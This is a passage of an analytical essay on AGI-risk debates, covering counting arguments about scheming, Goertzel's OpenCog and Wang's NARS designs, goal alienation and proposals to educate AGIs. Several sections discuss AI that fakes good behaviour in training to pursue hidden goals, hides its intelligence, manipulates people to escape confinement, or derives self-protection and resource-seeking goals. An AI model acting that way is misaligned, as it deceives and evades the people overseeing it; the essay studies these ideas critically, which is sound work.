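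Risk writers could also make their case without random draws. Sotala's outline does, and so does a reader who commented on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel that the argument for the Scary Idea was quite simple. The reader argued that a hard takeoff would give an AI enormous power, that its goals would become fixed, and that it would be very unlikely to arrive at human values by itself because they aren't a natural category. But Goertzel named five other people who, he said, had argued with him much as Salamon did. If he remembers those conversations accurately, he was answering an argument that the Institute's people did use in conversation, even if their stronger written work didn't depend on it.

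Another comment on the dialogue explains more usefully why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. The commenter wrote that LessWrong readers tended to imagine every AGI as essentially a computer program, while people like Goertzel imagined at least some of them as partly like persons. There are many possible designs between AIXI and a complete simulation of a human brain, and each side should start from the kind that the other has in mind. Further down, the discussion turned to the second factor in the formula, which the two sides should have been arguing about from the start. Someone argued that an AI designed on human-like principles will probably be human-like unless something goes wrong, and the reply was that it probably won't be human-like if something goes wrong "with high probability".

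### Counting the goals of trained networks

The dispute returned in the 2020s, when the leading AI systems were neural networks. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its developers train it by changing the weights a little at a time so that it makes fewer mistakes on a set of examples, usually with stochastic gradient descent. Nobody writes the network's goals down, so one can ask how many different goals would have led to the same good performance in training, and whether most of them are bad.

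The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out an argument of this kind in his report *Scheming AIs*. He uses "schemer" to mean an AI that behaves well during training because this will help it pursue some other goal later. According to the argument, an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. Since there are in this sense "more" schemers, we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal. Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version of the argument, in which he claimed only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and that the possibility deserves substantial weight.

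Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in February 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They pointed out that the same reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't learn anything. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that get those 992 right and give any answers whatsoever on the rest has about 430 million digits. Practically all of these functions give wrong answers on new problems, yet the trained network learned to add.

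Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to get the training examples right and fail on new ones, and found such networks close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. In one experiment the bad networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. Training evidently doesn't pick at random among the networks that fit the examples. Belrose and Pope blamed the assumption that it does on the principle of indifference, the rule that all possible outcomes should get the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They put the chance that scheming would emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

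Alex Turner (turntrout) wrote a memo after reading a draft of their essay. He worried that activists and lobbyists in Washington were asking for policies based on unsound arguments. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist claim that evolution is impossible because so few of the possible proteins work. Evolution doesn't try proteins at random, and both arguments make the mistake of ignoring the selection process.

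This argument repeats the builders' objection, replacing "nobody builds a random mind" with "nobody trains a random network", and it has the same limit. Belrose and Pope showed that counting possible behaviours is a terrible way to predict what training will produce. But they needed more than this to support their 0.1% estimate for the probability of scheming. A test on new sums would catch a network that can't add, but a capable schemer would pass because giving the right answers is part of its plan.

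Some replies to their essay defend a different count, that of the possible settings of a network's weights. Many settings can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours have more settings than complicated ones. Someone who counts settings will therefore expect networks to learn real patterns such as addition, so the parody no longer works. One commenter applied this to goals, arguing that "the goal is helpfulness" specifies a single goal, while "the goal is" followed by whatever is in memory is shorter and covers any goal, including aardvarks and abacuses. The commenter granted that deception takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against schemers, and that the argument has very little force if the AI isn't capable of scheming.

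A reviewer of the essay asked what counting the possibilities added to the argument if they were weighted by simplicity. The reviewer cited a video-game agent from a 2023 study by Langosco and colleagues. It had trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge, and had learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. Astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted the new levels, but the agent didn't learn any of them. Another commenter replied that any such argument needs some way of weighting the possibilities, and that under every reasonable weighting, most goals are still not what we want.

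Recent work doesn't agree about which side simplicity favours:

- *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that it favours honest AI, at least for a system that only forms theories about the world. A hidden goal makes a theory longer, and each extra bit halves its starting probability, so 10 bits make it 1,024 times less likely.
- *You Are What You Eat* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about AI that learns human values. Those values are full of exceptions and fine distinctions, and a shortcut that fits most of the training examples may be simpler than the real thing.
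- *Patterning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why learning might settle on a simple policy that earns less reward. A mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner may learn "go to the corner".

The first of these papers concerns a machine that predicts and the other two concern machines that learn what to do, so all three could be right, and the answer again depends on what people build. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) even uses a counting argument to support safety. It argues that dangerous predictors are a tiny share of all predictors if the harm in question needs many coordinated errors that wouldn't happen by chance. The argument also requires that training not push systematically towards that tiny share, and anyone who fears scheming would dispute that this condition holds.

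*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a more practical objection, that no known example of a wrongly learned goal comes close to what the catastrophe arguments require, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. This is some reason to doubt the high estimates. But the paper also raises the worry that an AI might have reasons to hide bad goals, which would make the lack of closer examples weaker evidence.

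A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* offered some estimates, warning that they were the first numbers to come to mind. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly might be one in 10 to the power of 9,999. Starting from a network that has already learned from a large body of data might raise this to around 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. Nearly the whole estimate therefore comes from beliefs about training, even though the commenter defends counting.

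The post's author, unlike Belrose and Pope, thinks counting provides a little evidence, and answered with a comparison from biology. Of all the strings of DNA that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet clever animals with legs are common, because evolution selected for legs. The author wrote that we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that selects just as reliably for not killing us.

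## Whether workable architectures must resemble the human mind

The AGI researchers had one argument that didn't depend on engineers choosing good designs. Any real AGI would have limited computing power and would have to cope with a world of people and the things they make. If those two conditions rule out nearly every design that doesn't work roughly as the human mind does, even a careless team would build something fairly human-like.

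In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017), Goertzel and Monroe began with the physical limit on how much information a system can process with a given amount of space, time and energy. Because of this limit, every real system will be better at some things than others. People, for example, are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen. With near-infinite computing power, a very short program could be almost optimally intelligent. On this view, a mind needs habits, separate kinds of memory and a way of directing attention only because it lacks the computing power to calculate everything.

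### How a world might shape a mind

Goertzel's next step was to ask which abilities a limited mind should specialize in. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a general score for intelligence, which adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × the agent's expected reward in that environment

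Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. A kitchen with a family in it would need an enormously long program, so it hardly affects the score.

Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, replaced this notion of simplicity with ease of communication among agents that have bodies and live in a community. He called the resulting set of weights the *embodied communication prior*. It gives heavy weight to situations that people can readily describe, demonstrate or point at, even if they need a long program.

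He made some further assumptions about what such agents tell each other and arrived at a mind with distinct but interacting memory systems. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012), an overview of his main AGI design, matches several of these systems to ways of communicating. Memory for facts goes with language, memory for skills goes with demonstration, and memory for what deserves attention goes with pointing.

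The result depends mostly on the choice of weights. Goertzel and Monroe conceded that scores of this kind always depend on who defines complexity, a difficulty that also affects claims about "most" possible minds. If you give most weight to the situations faced by social animals that use language, it isn't surprising that a mind rather like theirs scores best. Those weights are reasonable for a household robot, but much less so for a machine that designs chips or trades shares with other machines.

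Goertzel's other principle is more general. In the blog post *A Mind-World Correspondence Principle* (2011), he wrote that an intelligent mind needs a "nice mapping" from sequences of events in the world that lead towards its goals to sequences of its own states. A mapping f is nice if it preserves the way that a sequence divides into parts:

f(W₁ followed by W₂) ≈ f(W₁) followed by f(W₂)

W₁ and W₂ are two stretches of events. If making tea consists of boiling water and then pouring it, the mind's representation of making tea should consist of a part for boiling followed by a part for pouring. The match need only be approximate, and it matters most for the sequences that matter most to the mind's goals. (Goertzel's technical term for f is a "goal-weighted approximate functor". A functor is a mapping that preserves how things combine.)

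He used the principle to explain why minds seem to be full of hierarchies. The world contains many hierarchies that are relevant to our goals, so a mind that deals with it well must contain matching ones. A reader called David suggested instead that we might see hierarchies in the world because our brains are hierarchical. Nobody answered this objection, which is hard to dismiss because we have only human descriptions of the world to compare with the human mind.

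A bigger problem for the builders' objection is that the principle takes the mind's goals as given. It describes the structure a mind needs to pursue certain goals in a certain world, so we can't use it to predict which goals the mind will have. Minds with different goals can also need similar structure, as a burglar and a locksmith need much the same understanding of a lock.

Goertzel was also inconsistent about how much the principle rules out. In a conference paper also called *A Mind-World Correspondence Principle*, he wrote that an environment and a set of goals heavily constrain the structure of any system that can achieve the goals efficiently (Goertzel, 2013). But in his overview of CogPrime, he wrote that his philosophical principles, this one included, would suit "a very wide variety of concrete AGI designs". He had started CogPrime with human psychology and known algorithms, then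 shaped the combination to fit the principles and run on available hardware, rather than deriving the design from the principles.

CogPrime resembles the human mind largely because Goertzel decided to start from it. That still supports the AGI researchers' objection, which concerns what people will choose to build, but it doesn't show that a team with different preferences would have to build something similar.

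### OpenCog: what "roughly human-like" meant

CogPrime is an AGI design that Goertzel's group partly built in the OpenCog software. Goertzel warned that CogPrime was not a model of how people think or how their brains work. He borrowed heavily from cognitive psychology but departed from it wherever a computer could do better.

Most of the system's knowledge sits in one large network, the AtomSpace. Its nodes stand for things such as *cat*, *mouse* and *eat*, and its links record relations among them, for instance that cats eat mice. Each item can have a truth value, which records how likely it is to be true, and an importance value, which determines how much attention it gets. The design then treats six kinds of memory differently:

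| Memory | What it holds | How CogPrime handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Facts and beliefs | Probabilistic logic (PLN) |
| Procedural | How to do things | Small programs, which a search method (MOSES) improves |
| Episodic | Remembered and imagined events | An internal simulation of the world |
| Sensory | Sights, sounds and movements | Layered neural networks |
| Attentional | What deserves processing time or storage | An artificial economy of importance (ECAN) |
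| Intentional | Goals and subgoals | PLN and ECAN together |

Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, put their hopes in the way these parts interact. "Cognitive synergy" means that when one process gets stuck, another can take over the problem. Goertzel gave the example of a robot at a preschool that wants to know whether Bob, a new playmate, will become a regular visitor:

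1. PLN, short for Probabilistic Logic Networks, lists the rules and stored facts that might answer the question, and estimates from earlier reasoning how likely each is to help.
2. It follows the promising ones. These usually raise further questions, which it handles in the same way.
3. If nothing looks promising, the system gives MOSES a list of people who became regular visitors and a list of people who didn't. MOSES generates many small programs for telling the two groups apart, keeps the better ones and makes new programs from them. It might discover that older men in ties rarely come back.
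4. Bob turns out to be an older man in a tuxedo, which the rule doesn't cover. PLN works out that a tuxedo is a similar kind of formal dress, and concludes that he probably won't return either.

ECAN keeps this from taking too long by directing the system's effort. It gives each item one number that controls how much processor time the item gets and another that controls whether it stays in memory. Importance spreads along links between items, so if the robot builds a tower of blocks, its memories of other towers and of people who have seen towers become easier to use.

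The system chooses its actions with rules of the form:

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal, with probability p

This rule means that if the context holds and the system carries out the procedure, it can expect to achieve the goal with probability p. One of OpenCog's virtual dogs might have the goal of getting food and know that begging has worked before, so it would look for a context in which begging is likely to succeed, probably one with a friendly person in it. The dog can fill in whichever part of the rule is missing, and can invent new concepts to do so. Goertzel imagined a virtual dog noticing what several mean dogs had in common and forming the concept of a pit bull without being taught it.

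The virtual dogs that the group actually built in 2007 and 2008 were more modest. They learned tricks by imitation and reward, explored their surroundings and answered simple questions in English, but Goertzel admitted that their intelligence wasn't closely comparable to a real dog's. When he debated Muehlhauser in January 2012, he estimated that his team had implemented perhaps half of the design. OpenCog succeeded Webmind and the Novamente Cognition Engine, and OpenCog Hyperon later succeeded it. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel wrote that nobody, including him, had yet built a human-level AGI.

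OpenCog's design shows clearly what Goertzel wanted to build, but not how a mature mind of this kind would behave. Cognitive synergy also makes the design hard to test in stages. Goertzel and Monroe noted that ten processes might work very well together even though no five of them do. If so, a half-built system may reveal little about the finished one, which is a problem for Goertzel's plan to learn about the safety of advanced AGI by experimenting with early versions.

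Later events have weakened the claim that limited computing power makes such an architecture necessary. In his overview, Goertzel argued that decades of practice strongly suggested that a single memory structure couldn't produce an effective general system. Today's language models do much of what he hoped for with one main kind of trained network, without six purpose-built memory systems.

### NARS and the quarrel over AIXI

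Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is human-like in a more abstract sense. It uses a single logic for reasoning, learning and planning, whereas OpenCog combines several methods. Wang designed NARS around the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR), which is part of his definition of intelligence.

To cope with too little knowledge, NARS attaches two numbers to each belief:

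frequency = favourable evidence ÷ all evidence

confidence = all evidence ÷ (all evidence + 1)

Suppose NARS has observed ten ravens and nine were black. Its belief that ravens are black has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91, where the 1 is a setting that the designer can change. After a thousand ravens, 900 of them black, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is about 0.999. Confidence never reaches 1, however many ravens NARS observes, so later experience can always revise what it has learned.

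To cope with too little time and memory, NARS works on many tasks at once and gives more time to those with higher priority. It reports the best answer it has found so far and may improve on it later. When its memory is full, it discards the items with the lowest priority. People cope with these limits in much the same way, and Wang meant this kind of similarity when he told Muehlhauser that an AGI would follow roughly the same principles as the human mind.

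AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, never has to do any of this because it has unlimited computing power. In their dialogue, Wang argued from this difference as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.
2. AIXI doesn't operate under that limit, so it isn't intelligent.
3. NARS differs from AIXI in fundamental ways and doesn't approximate it.
4. Most of Muehlhauser's conclusions are about systems like AIXI, so they don't apply to NARS or to most other AGI projects.

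Muehlhauser replied that his conclusions didn't depend on AIXI. His and Salamon's broader definition covered both AIXI-like systems and systems that obey AIKR, if somebody got them to work. He was happy to replace the word "intelligence" with "ability to achieve one's goals". He also asked whether Wang really believed that nobody would ever build a machine better at this than people, and whether he thought humans were close to a natural ceiling. Wang didn't answer these questions directly and went back to his main points.

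Wang was right about some of the claims at issue. Hutter's proof that AIXI acts optimally assumes unlimited computing power, so we can't use it to predict what NARS will do. But the argument that a machine with goals would find extra money and computers useful doesn't assume this. It applies even better to NARS, which is always short of time and memory, than to AIXI, which already has all the computing power it could use. Wang's better defence was that experience keeps changing the goals of a system like his, so nobody can assume what it would want the extra resources for.

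Wang did not think that AIKR made machines safe either. He wrote that even if everyone agreed on an AI's goals and found a way to enforce them, the AI could still do damage through ignorance in a new situation. He concluded that no intelligent system could be guaranteed safe. A machine might be safe if all the factors that determine its behaviour were fixed, but it would then be an ordinary computer.

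Goertzel had a similar argument with Muehlhauser about probability theory, which Muehlhauser regarded as the ideal that all good reasoning approximates. One standard justification for the theory assumes that a reasoner who reaches the same conclusion by different routes will always give it the same probability. Goertzel pointed out that only a mind with arbitrarily large computing power could do this, and that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing power is very limited.

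His own practice was less strict. OpenCog's search for programs favours short ones. He took that preference from Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction on which Hutter based AIXI, so an ideal that nobody can build can evidently still help people design real systems.

### The cost of explicit goals

Goertzel also doubted that the single-minded machines in the Institute's examples could be built with limited computing power. He and Muehlhauser discussed a superintelligence whose only goal was to rearrange every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought that such a machine would keep its goal, but Goertzel suspected that nobody could build one, because pursuing explicit goals takes much more computation than many other intelligent processes do.

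If an agent has ten possible actions at each step, comparing every twelve-step plan means considering a trillion plans, while acting from habit may take only a single look-up. Goertzel concluded that a real, highly intelligent system would probably have to leave part of its behaviour to implicit processes that operate without conscious deliberation and interact with the world in complicated ways.

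CogPrime includes both goal-directed and spontaneous processes. Goertzel observed that an agent will be better at building a surprising structure out of blocks on request if it has already spent a lot of time playing with blocks for no particular reason.

This much is convincing, and it counts against treating every AGI as a perfect maximizer. Goertzel also claimed that such a system would drift away from goals as stupid as the Mickey Mouse plan, but he admitted that this was only a "strong intuition" and that he had no rigorous argument for it. He added that the Institute had no rigorous argument for the opposite view either.

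There are two reasons to doubt the intuition. First, habits usually serve the goals that produced them. An experienced chess player makes the first ten moves without calculating, but still wants to win. Second, kind goals don't generally take less computation than silly ones. It is fairly easy to check whether some molecules look like Mickey Mouse, but very hard to calculate what is good for people. A machine short of computing power would therefore have more reason to replace the goal of helping people with a rough shortcut.

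### Similar workings, different motives

Even if every workable AGI had human-like memory, reasoning and attention, this resemblance would make it safer only if its motives were also human-like. Neither Goertzel's design nor Wang's gives much reason to expect such motives.

In CogPrime's rule for choosing actions, the goal is a separate term. For a robot at preschool, Goertzel suggested goals such as pleasing the teacher, learning new things and protecting its body. Somebody could replace "pleasing the teacher" with "obtaining the teacher's bank details", and PLN, MOSES and ECAN would work as before. The robot would still need to understand the teacher, and its human-like architecture might help it do that well.

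Wang told Muehlhauser that the likeness was limited, because an AGI's behaviour also depends on its body, its initial motivation and its individual experience, which are "not necessarily human-like". He thought that a system's intelligence came mainly from its design and was "morally neutral", since designers could give it any goals to begin with. He therefore relied on education to make an AGI behave well. He shared Goertzel's view that real AGIs would work somewhat like us, but he didn't infer that they would care about the same things.

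Some of what makes people decent may also come from parts of human life that these designs leave out, such as having a body that gets hurt and a long childhood spent depending on others. Goertzel wanted an AGI to have roughly human-like senses and ways of acting, but he called this "just a dramatic convenience" rather than a necessity, and said nobody knew how close the imitation had to be. He expected a finished CogPrime system to differ significantly from humans in its strengths and weaknesses.

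Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the mind he had in view would differ from a human one in one respect, a "non-human-like propensity" to act rationally on its goals. He saw this as an improvement on people, who often fail to live up to their values. A central claim of his CogPrime overview is that an AGI with sensible ethical goals and rigorous reasoning about how to achieve them should reliably behave much more ethically than any human.

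That may be true if the goals are right, but the same trait worried the Institute. People who adopt a terrible goal often don't follow it through because they get bored, feel disgusted or listen to their friends. A machine that acted on its goals more consistently than we do would carry them out more thoroughly, even if they were slightly wrong.

It is also hard to reconcile with Goertzel's argument about the demands of explicit goals. He could consistently hold that an AGI would be more goal-driven than a person but less so than AIXI. But if implicit processes are supposed to protect us from a machine with a stupid goal, that protection weakens as the machine moves towards goal-driven rationality.

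### Programs and persons

Readers of the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued about the same gap between workings and motives. One commenter said that LessWrong readers picture AGIs as programs, while people like Goertzel picture them as partly like persons. According to the commenter, Goertzel's side wanted to build something about half program and half person, while LessWrong's wanted learning algorithms on top of a sound theory of decisions, which would be "even more AIXI-like than AIXI is". The commenter complained that LessWrong readers tended to assume, but seldom argued, that person-like AIs wouldn't be person-like enough.

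Another reader accused them of circular reasoning, arguing that anyone who assumes an AI is nothing like a person will naturally conclude that somebody has to add human values to it, while anyone who assumes it is human-like will expect it to have those values already or to pick them up from the people around it. Somebody else replied that humans are only one kind of person, so a person-like AI needn't have human values, and that thinking of an AI as human-like doesn't make it so. The first reader answered that Goertzel wasn't talking about building non-human persons.

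He didn't intend to build a non-human person, but a mind that reasons with probabilistic logic, evolves its skills as small programs and acts on its goals more consistently than anyone alive would be one, if it were a person at all. A third reader preferred a similar AI, one that knew what people want but lacked their biases and incoherent moral intuitions. Anyone who wants that has to explain which human traits the machine should keep and how it will acquire them.

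## Whether teaching can give a machine human values

The AGI researchers answered that a machine would acquire its values much as children do, from the people who bring it up. Wang relied on this argument the most. In his April 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, he said that if intelligence is adaptive, as he believed, a friendly AI will be mainly the result of "proper education, not proper design". He thought that demanding that engineers design a safe AI was like requiring parents to give birth only to a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal.

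### Education in place of design

Wang argued that two machines with the same design and initial goals could develop very different goals if they had different experiences. The designer chooses only the design and the initial goals, so whoever controls the machine's experience, especially in its early years, has the most influence over its morals.

In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang lists what shapes the behaviour of a system like his own NARS:

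1. The core, which contains the logic, is the same in every copy and never changes.
2. The operations are whatever sensors, motors and software tools the system can use.
3. The initial memory may be empty, or engineers may load it with goals and beliefs.
4. During education time, a tutor (a person or another computer) controls what the system experiences.
5. During exploration time, the system goes out into the world and learns on its own.

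A student being educated does more than store rules in memory. It works on the material and reorganizes its own goals and beliefs in response, so the teacher needs a plan and a good understanding of how this particular student learns. Wang was still willing to load some goals and beliefs at the start, in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics.

Unlike parents, engineers could also copy the memory of one properly educated system into others, which would then not need to be taught. They could do this for a million machines, but any mistake the teacher had missed would spread to all of them.

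Wang admitted that education guarantees nothing, because in practice nobody can fully control what a complicated system experiences. He compared AI researchers to parents, who know that a friendly child is usually the product of upbringing but should always be ready for surprises.

He didn't expect anyone to prove a theory of AGI education in advance, either. He thought people would learn most of it by dealing with baby AGIs. Muehlhauser fairly replied that most of the open problems on his list didn't require a baby AGI. For example, nobody knows exactly what humans want, which a teacher would need to know, and philosophers and computer scientists could start on that straight away.

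Readers of the dialogue argued about the comparison with children. One wrote that we are terrible at educating children, that they routinely grow up to be awful people, and that an AI would lack the drives and physical limits that make most adults fairly predictable. Another answered that children on average grow up to be average people, seldom Genghis Khan, and that an AI only has to turn out as well. Somebody then asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The reply was that some people are already far cleverer than the rest of us and we don't generally fear them. This isn't very reassuring, because even the cleverest person alive depends on other people for food and electricity, and the police can arrest her.

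The first reader also noticed a gap in Wang's case. If nobody can design a safe AI, that may be a reason not to fund research on safe designs, but it doesn't justify continuing to build AGI at full speed.

### How a derived goal can take over

Wang's confidence in education came from his account of how goals develop. An *original* goal comes from outside the system, while a *derived* goal is one the system works out for itself as a way to achieve another goal. He counted people's innate drives as original and all their other motives as derived. A machine needs derived goals because it can't achieve something as complex as "serve people" in a single step.

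NARS doesn't act on every goal it derives, because some may conflict. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang gives each event a *desire-value*, which measures how desirable the event is, given all the goals the system has considered. The desire-value is the truth-value of the statement "this event is desired", so it has a frequency and a confidence, like the truth-value of any belief. The system pursues only events whose desire-values are high enough.

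Here is an invented example, much simpler than anything NARS would do:

1. Designers give a household robot the original goal of pleasing a family.
2. The robot notices that the family is pleased when the living-room floor is clear, so it derives the goal of clearing the floor.
3. Over 50 evenings, it collects 45 pieces of evidence that a clear floor is desirable and five that it isn't. The frequency is 45/50, or 0.9, and the confidence is 50/51, or about 0.98. The robot now clears the floor every evening.
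4. Its memory fills up, and it discards the record of why it began. It keeps the goal.
5. One evening a child builds a railway across the room, and the whole family is delighted. This adds one piece of evidence against clearing the floor, and the frequency falls to 45/51, or about 0.88. The robot packs the railway away and upsets the people it was supposed to please.

It would take 41 such evenings in a row to bring the frequency below a half. A good teacher who noticed the problem could save time by teaching the exception separately, as a rule that toys stay out while someone is playing with them.

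Wang called this *goal alienation*. It begins when a means becomes an end in itself, which the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy in 1937. Wang thought it was unavoidable in a system with limited resources, which can't keep track of where every goal came from. It is also often useful, because a derived goal may serve some other purpose later. Engineers could allow only derived goals that provably agree with the original ones, but he said the result would be an ordinary computer that does what its users literally ask.

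He pointed out that many things we admire in people, including music, games and science done for its own sake, come from goal alienation. He is right, but the comparison should worry anyone who hopes to choose a machine's goals. Natural selection gave our ancestors drives that led them to have more surviving children, but many of their descendants use contraception and play chess. We are content with this because the new goals are ours. If an AI's goals moved equally far from the ones we gave it, we might be unhappy with the result even if the AI were content.

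In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, a paper for the December 2012 AGI conference, Wang applied this account to the ethics of AI. He argued that an AGI should have many goals, some of them vague and some in conflict, and that it can't consider them all in every decision. Designers and users are responsible for the goals they put in, but except in very simple situations nobody can guarantee that the goals the system derives from them will be consistent with the originals. Judging by his book, Wang thought this inconsistency was both unavoidable and desirable.

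Yudkowsky's plan for Friendly AI assumed that an AI could remain "knowably stable in its goals" while rewriting itself many times. Wang objected that the AI would have to know the exact consequences of its own changes, which is impossible without unlimited resources. Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AGI would want to protect itself and acquire resources. Wang agreed that an AGI would very probably derive these goals, but said that its other goals would restrain them. Everybody has some goals that would be dangerous if pursued at all costs. His solution, for people and machines alike, was to keep such goals from becoming dominant rather than to prevent them from forming.

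This is roughly how decent people manage, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks that wanting more money must lead to robbing banks. But by Wang's own account, many events together determine which goal dominates at any moment, and no teacher controls them all. The goal of acquiring resources also has an unusual advantage, because money and computing power help with nearly any other goal a machine might have. The machine would therefore keep finding new evidence that they are desirable.

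### Goertzel's preschool

Goertzel worked out in more detail what an AGI's education might involve, much of it with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, a colleague at Novamente. Their paper *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* covers both how people should treat an early AGI and which principles they should teach it. They suggested that an AGI should act on a logically coherent set of principles and see them applied in its own experience.

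In 2008 the two presented a theory of how an AGI's ethics might mature, at AGI-08's *Workshop on the Sociocultural, Ethical and Futurological Implications of Artificial General Intelligence*. They combined Lawrence Kohlberg's account of how people learn to reason about justice with Carol Gilligan's account of how they learn to care about one another, and tied both to the growth of general thinking ability that Jean Piaget had described in children. There are four stages:

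| Stage | Thinking | Treatment of others |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | Some empathy, but erratic; no consistent regard for other people's rights or feelings |
| Conventional | Concrete | Grasps fairness, law and the Golden Rule; feels most for those who resemble it |
| Mature | Formal and abstract | Uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people, and tries to make its principles coherent |
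| Enlightened | Reflective | Feels compassion for all sentient beings, gives up moral certainty and watches for its own lapses |

To reach the mature stage, a mind has to combine logic with empathy. Four years later, Goertzel and Pitt amended this to say that the mind has to combine the kinds of ethics that go with all six of OpenCog's types of memory. An AGI would compare a new dilemma with similar ones it remembered, mirror other people's feelings, reason from principles and follow good habits. It would also notice when a situation raised an ethical question, and consider whether its ends justified its means.

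The theory is a reasonable summary of how some psychologists think people develop, but it is weak evidence about machines. A child who can't yet think abstractly may well be unable to apply an abstract principle of justice. A machine, though, might discuss justice at length before showing any sign of caring about anyone, and then it wouldn't fit the table at all.

In *AGI Preschool*, Bugaj and Goertzel (2009) described an environment loosely modelled on human preschools, where people could teach and test early AGI systems. They detailed how to build one in an online virtual world, included tasks for assessing the systems, and considered where the systems might go after preschool. The "AGI toddler" that Goertzel hoped to raise money for could have learned in this sort of environment.

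In *Nine Ways*, Goertzel and Pitt also advised the teachers. They thought lectures on the abstract nature of justice would be wasted on an AGI that hadn't yet learned to share with its peers. Lessons, they argued, should concern situations that matter in the AGI's own life, and it should have to make real decisions as well as discuss imaginary ones. Its teachers should explain why they are rewarding or reproaching it. They should also visibly follow their own principles, because an AGI that hears one thing and sees another will form conflicting memories, although it may learn something subtle about human ethics if it asks about the discrepancy.

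They also hoped that many different people would teach an AGI at the same time, through the characters it controlled in virtual worlds. They suggested giving more weight to feedback from players whom others accept socially, which might be judged by how often people seek them out again. This would make it harder for a few vandals to corrupt the AGI, but popularity is a poor guide to virtue, and a charming bully's feedback might count for more than a shy, honest player's.

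Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to stay in contact with people after its schooling. It would have a strong built-in motivation to consult them and other AGIs while it was improving itself, even if this slowed it down. They noted that this was almost the opposite of "boxing", in which developers isolate an AGI as much as possible. More contact gives more people a chance to notice that something is wrong, but it also gives a manipulative AGI more people to influence.

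Very little of the moral education Goertzel and Pitt described existed when they wrote. Their team still only intended to use human players as teachers in a shared game world. The characters it was running had a motivation system based on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, with demands such as energy, certainty and "affiliation", the wish for company and attention. Goertzel and Pitt said the team had not chosen these demands to promote friendliness and was mainly studying how they interacted. The team had taught tricks to its virtual dogs, but that is little evidence of whether a much more intelligent system would keep the values it had learned. Goertzel and Pitt thought it impossible to quantify how far their methods would improve the odds.

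Wang returned to the subject in *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015), which argued that any practical AGI would have to start out knowing very little, and so would be fairly harmless while people taught it. The three thought a baby AGI couldn't persuade people to release it from confinement or hide its real intelligence, and that its developers would notice if it began to improve itself radically or learn about warfare. They also thought the developers would have time to intervene, since it wouldn't go from harmless to threatening in a single step. They proposed guiding it through Goertzel and Bugaj's moral stages and letting it develop only as far as people were comfortable with.

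This position paper contains no experiment, and some of its reassurances conflict. Bieger and colleagues wrote that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it lacks and hasn't been trained in. But they also wrote that a true AGI must cope with environments its designers never foresaw, and such a machine would presumably pick up skills nobody had taught it. They suggested, too, that an AI aware of its own fallibility would hesitate to attack humanity, because failure might mean its own destruction. If so, its good behavior would come from caution, which might not last once it became more powerful.

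### The detached lever

Yudkowsky had already answered plans of this kind in a 2008 post, *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The title comes from a television story he had heard second-hand, in which a spaceship crew captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain pries a lever off the alien ship and takes it home, and afterwards his own ship can pass through asteroids too. The lever should do nothing by itself, because it only sets off machinery elsewhere in the alien ship. Yudkowsky argued that a kind upbringing is a similar lever, and that it acts on machinery that natural selection built into children over millions of years.

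He supported this with an example from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more complicated genes than one that always has a thick coat, because it also needs a way to sense the cold and grow fur in response. Someone who sees the fur grow when the cold arrives may think the cold alone caused it. Similarly, a child who returns kindness for kindness needs more inherited machinery than one who would be kind regardless.

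Yudkowsky invited anyone who doubted this to try raising a fish as a Mormon. He added that even human children don't simply copy what is around them. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-formed languages end up speaking a creole with proper grammar. The Soviet Union found that no amount of childhood indoctrination would make people perfectly selfless workers, because humans have no inherited tendency to become selfless in response to any known childhood.

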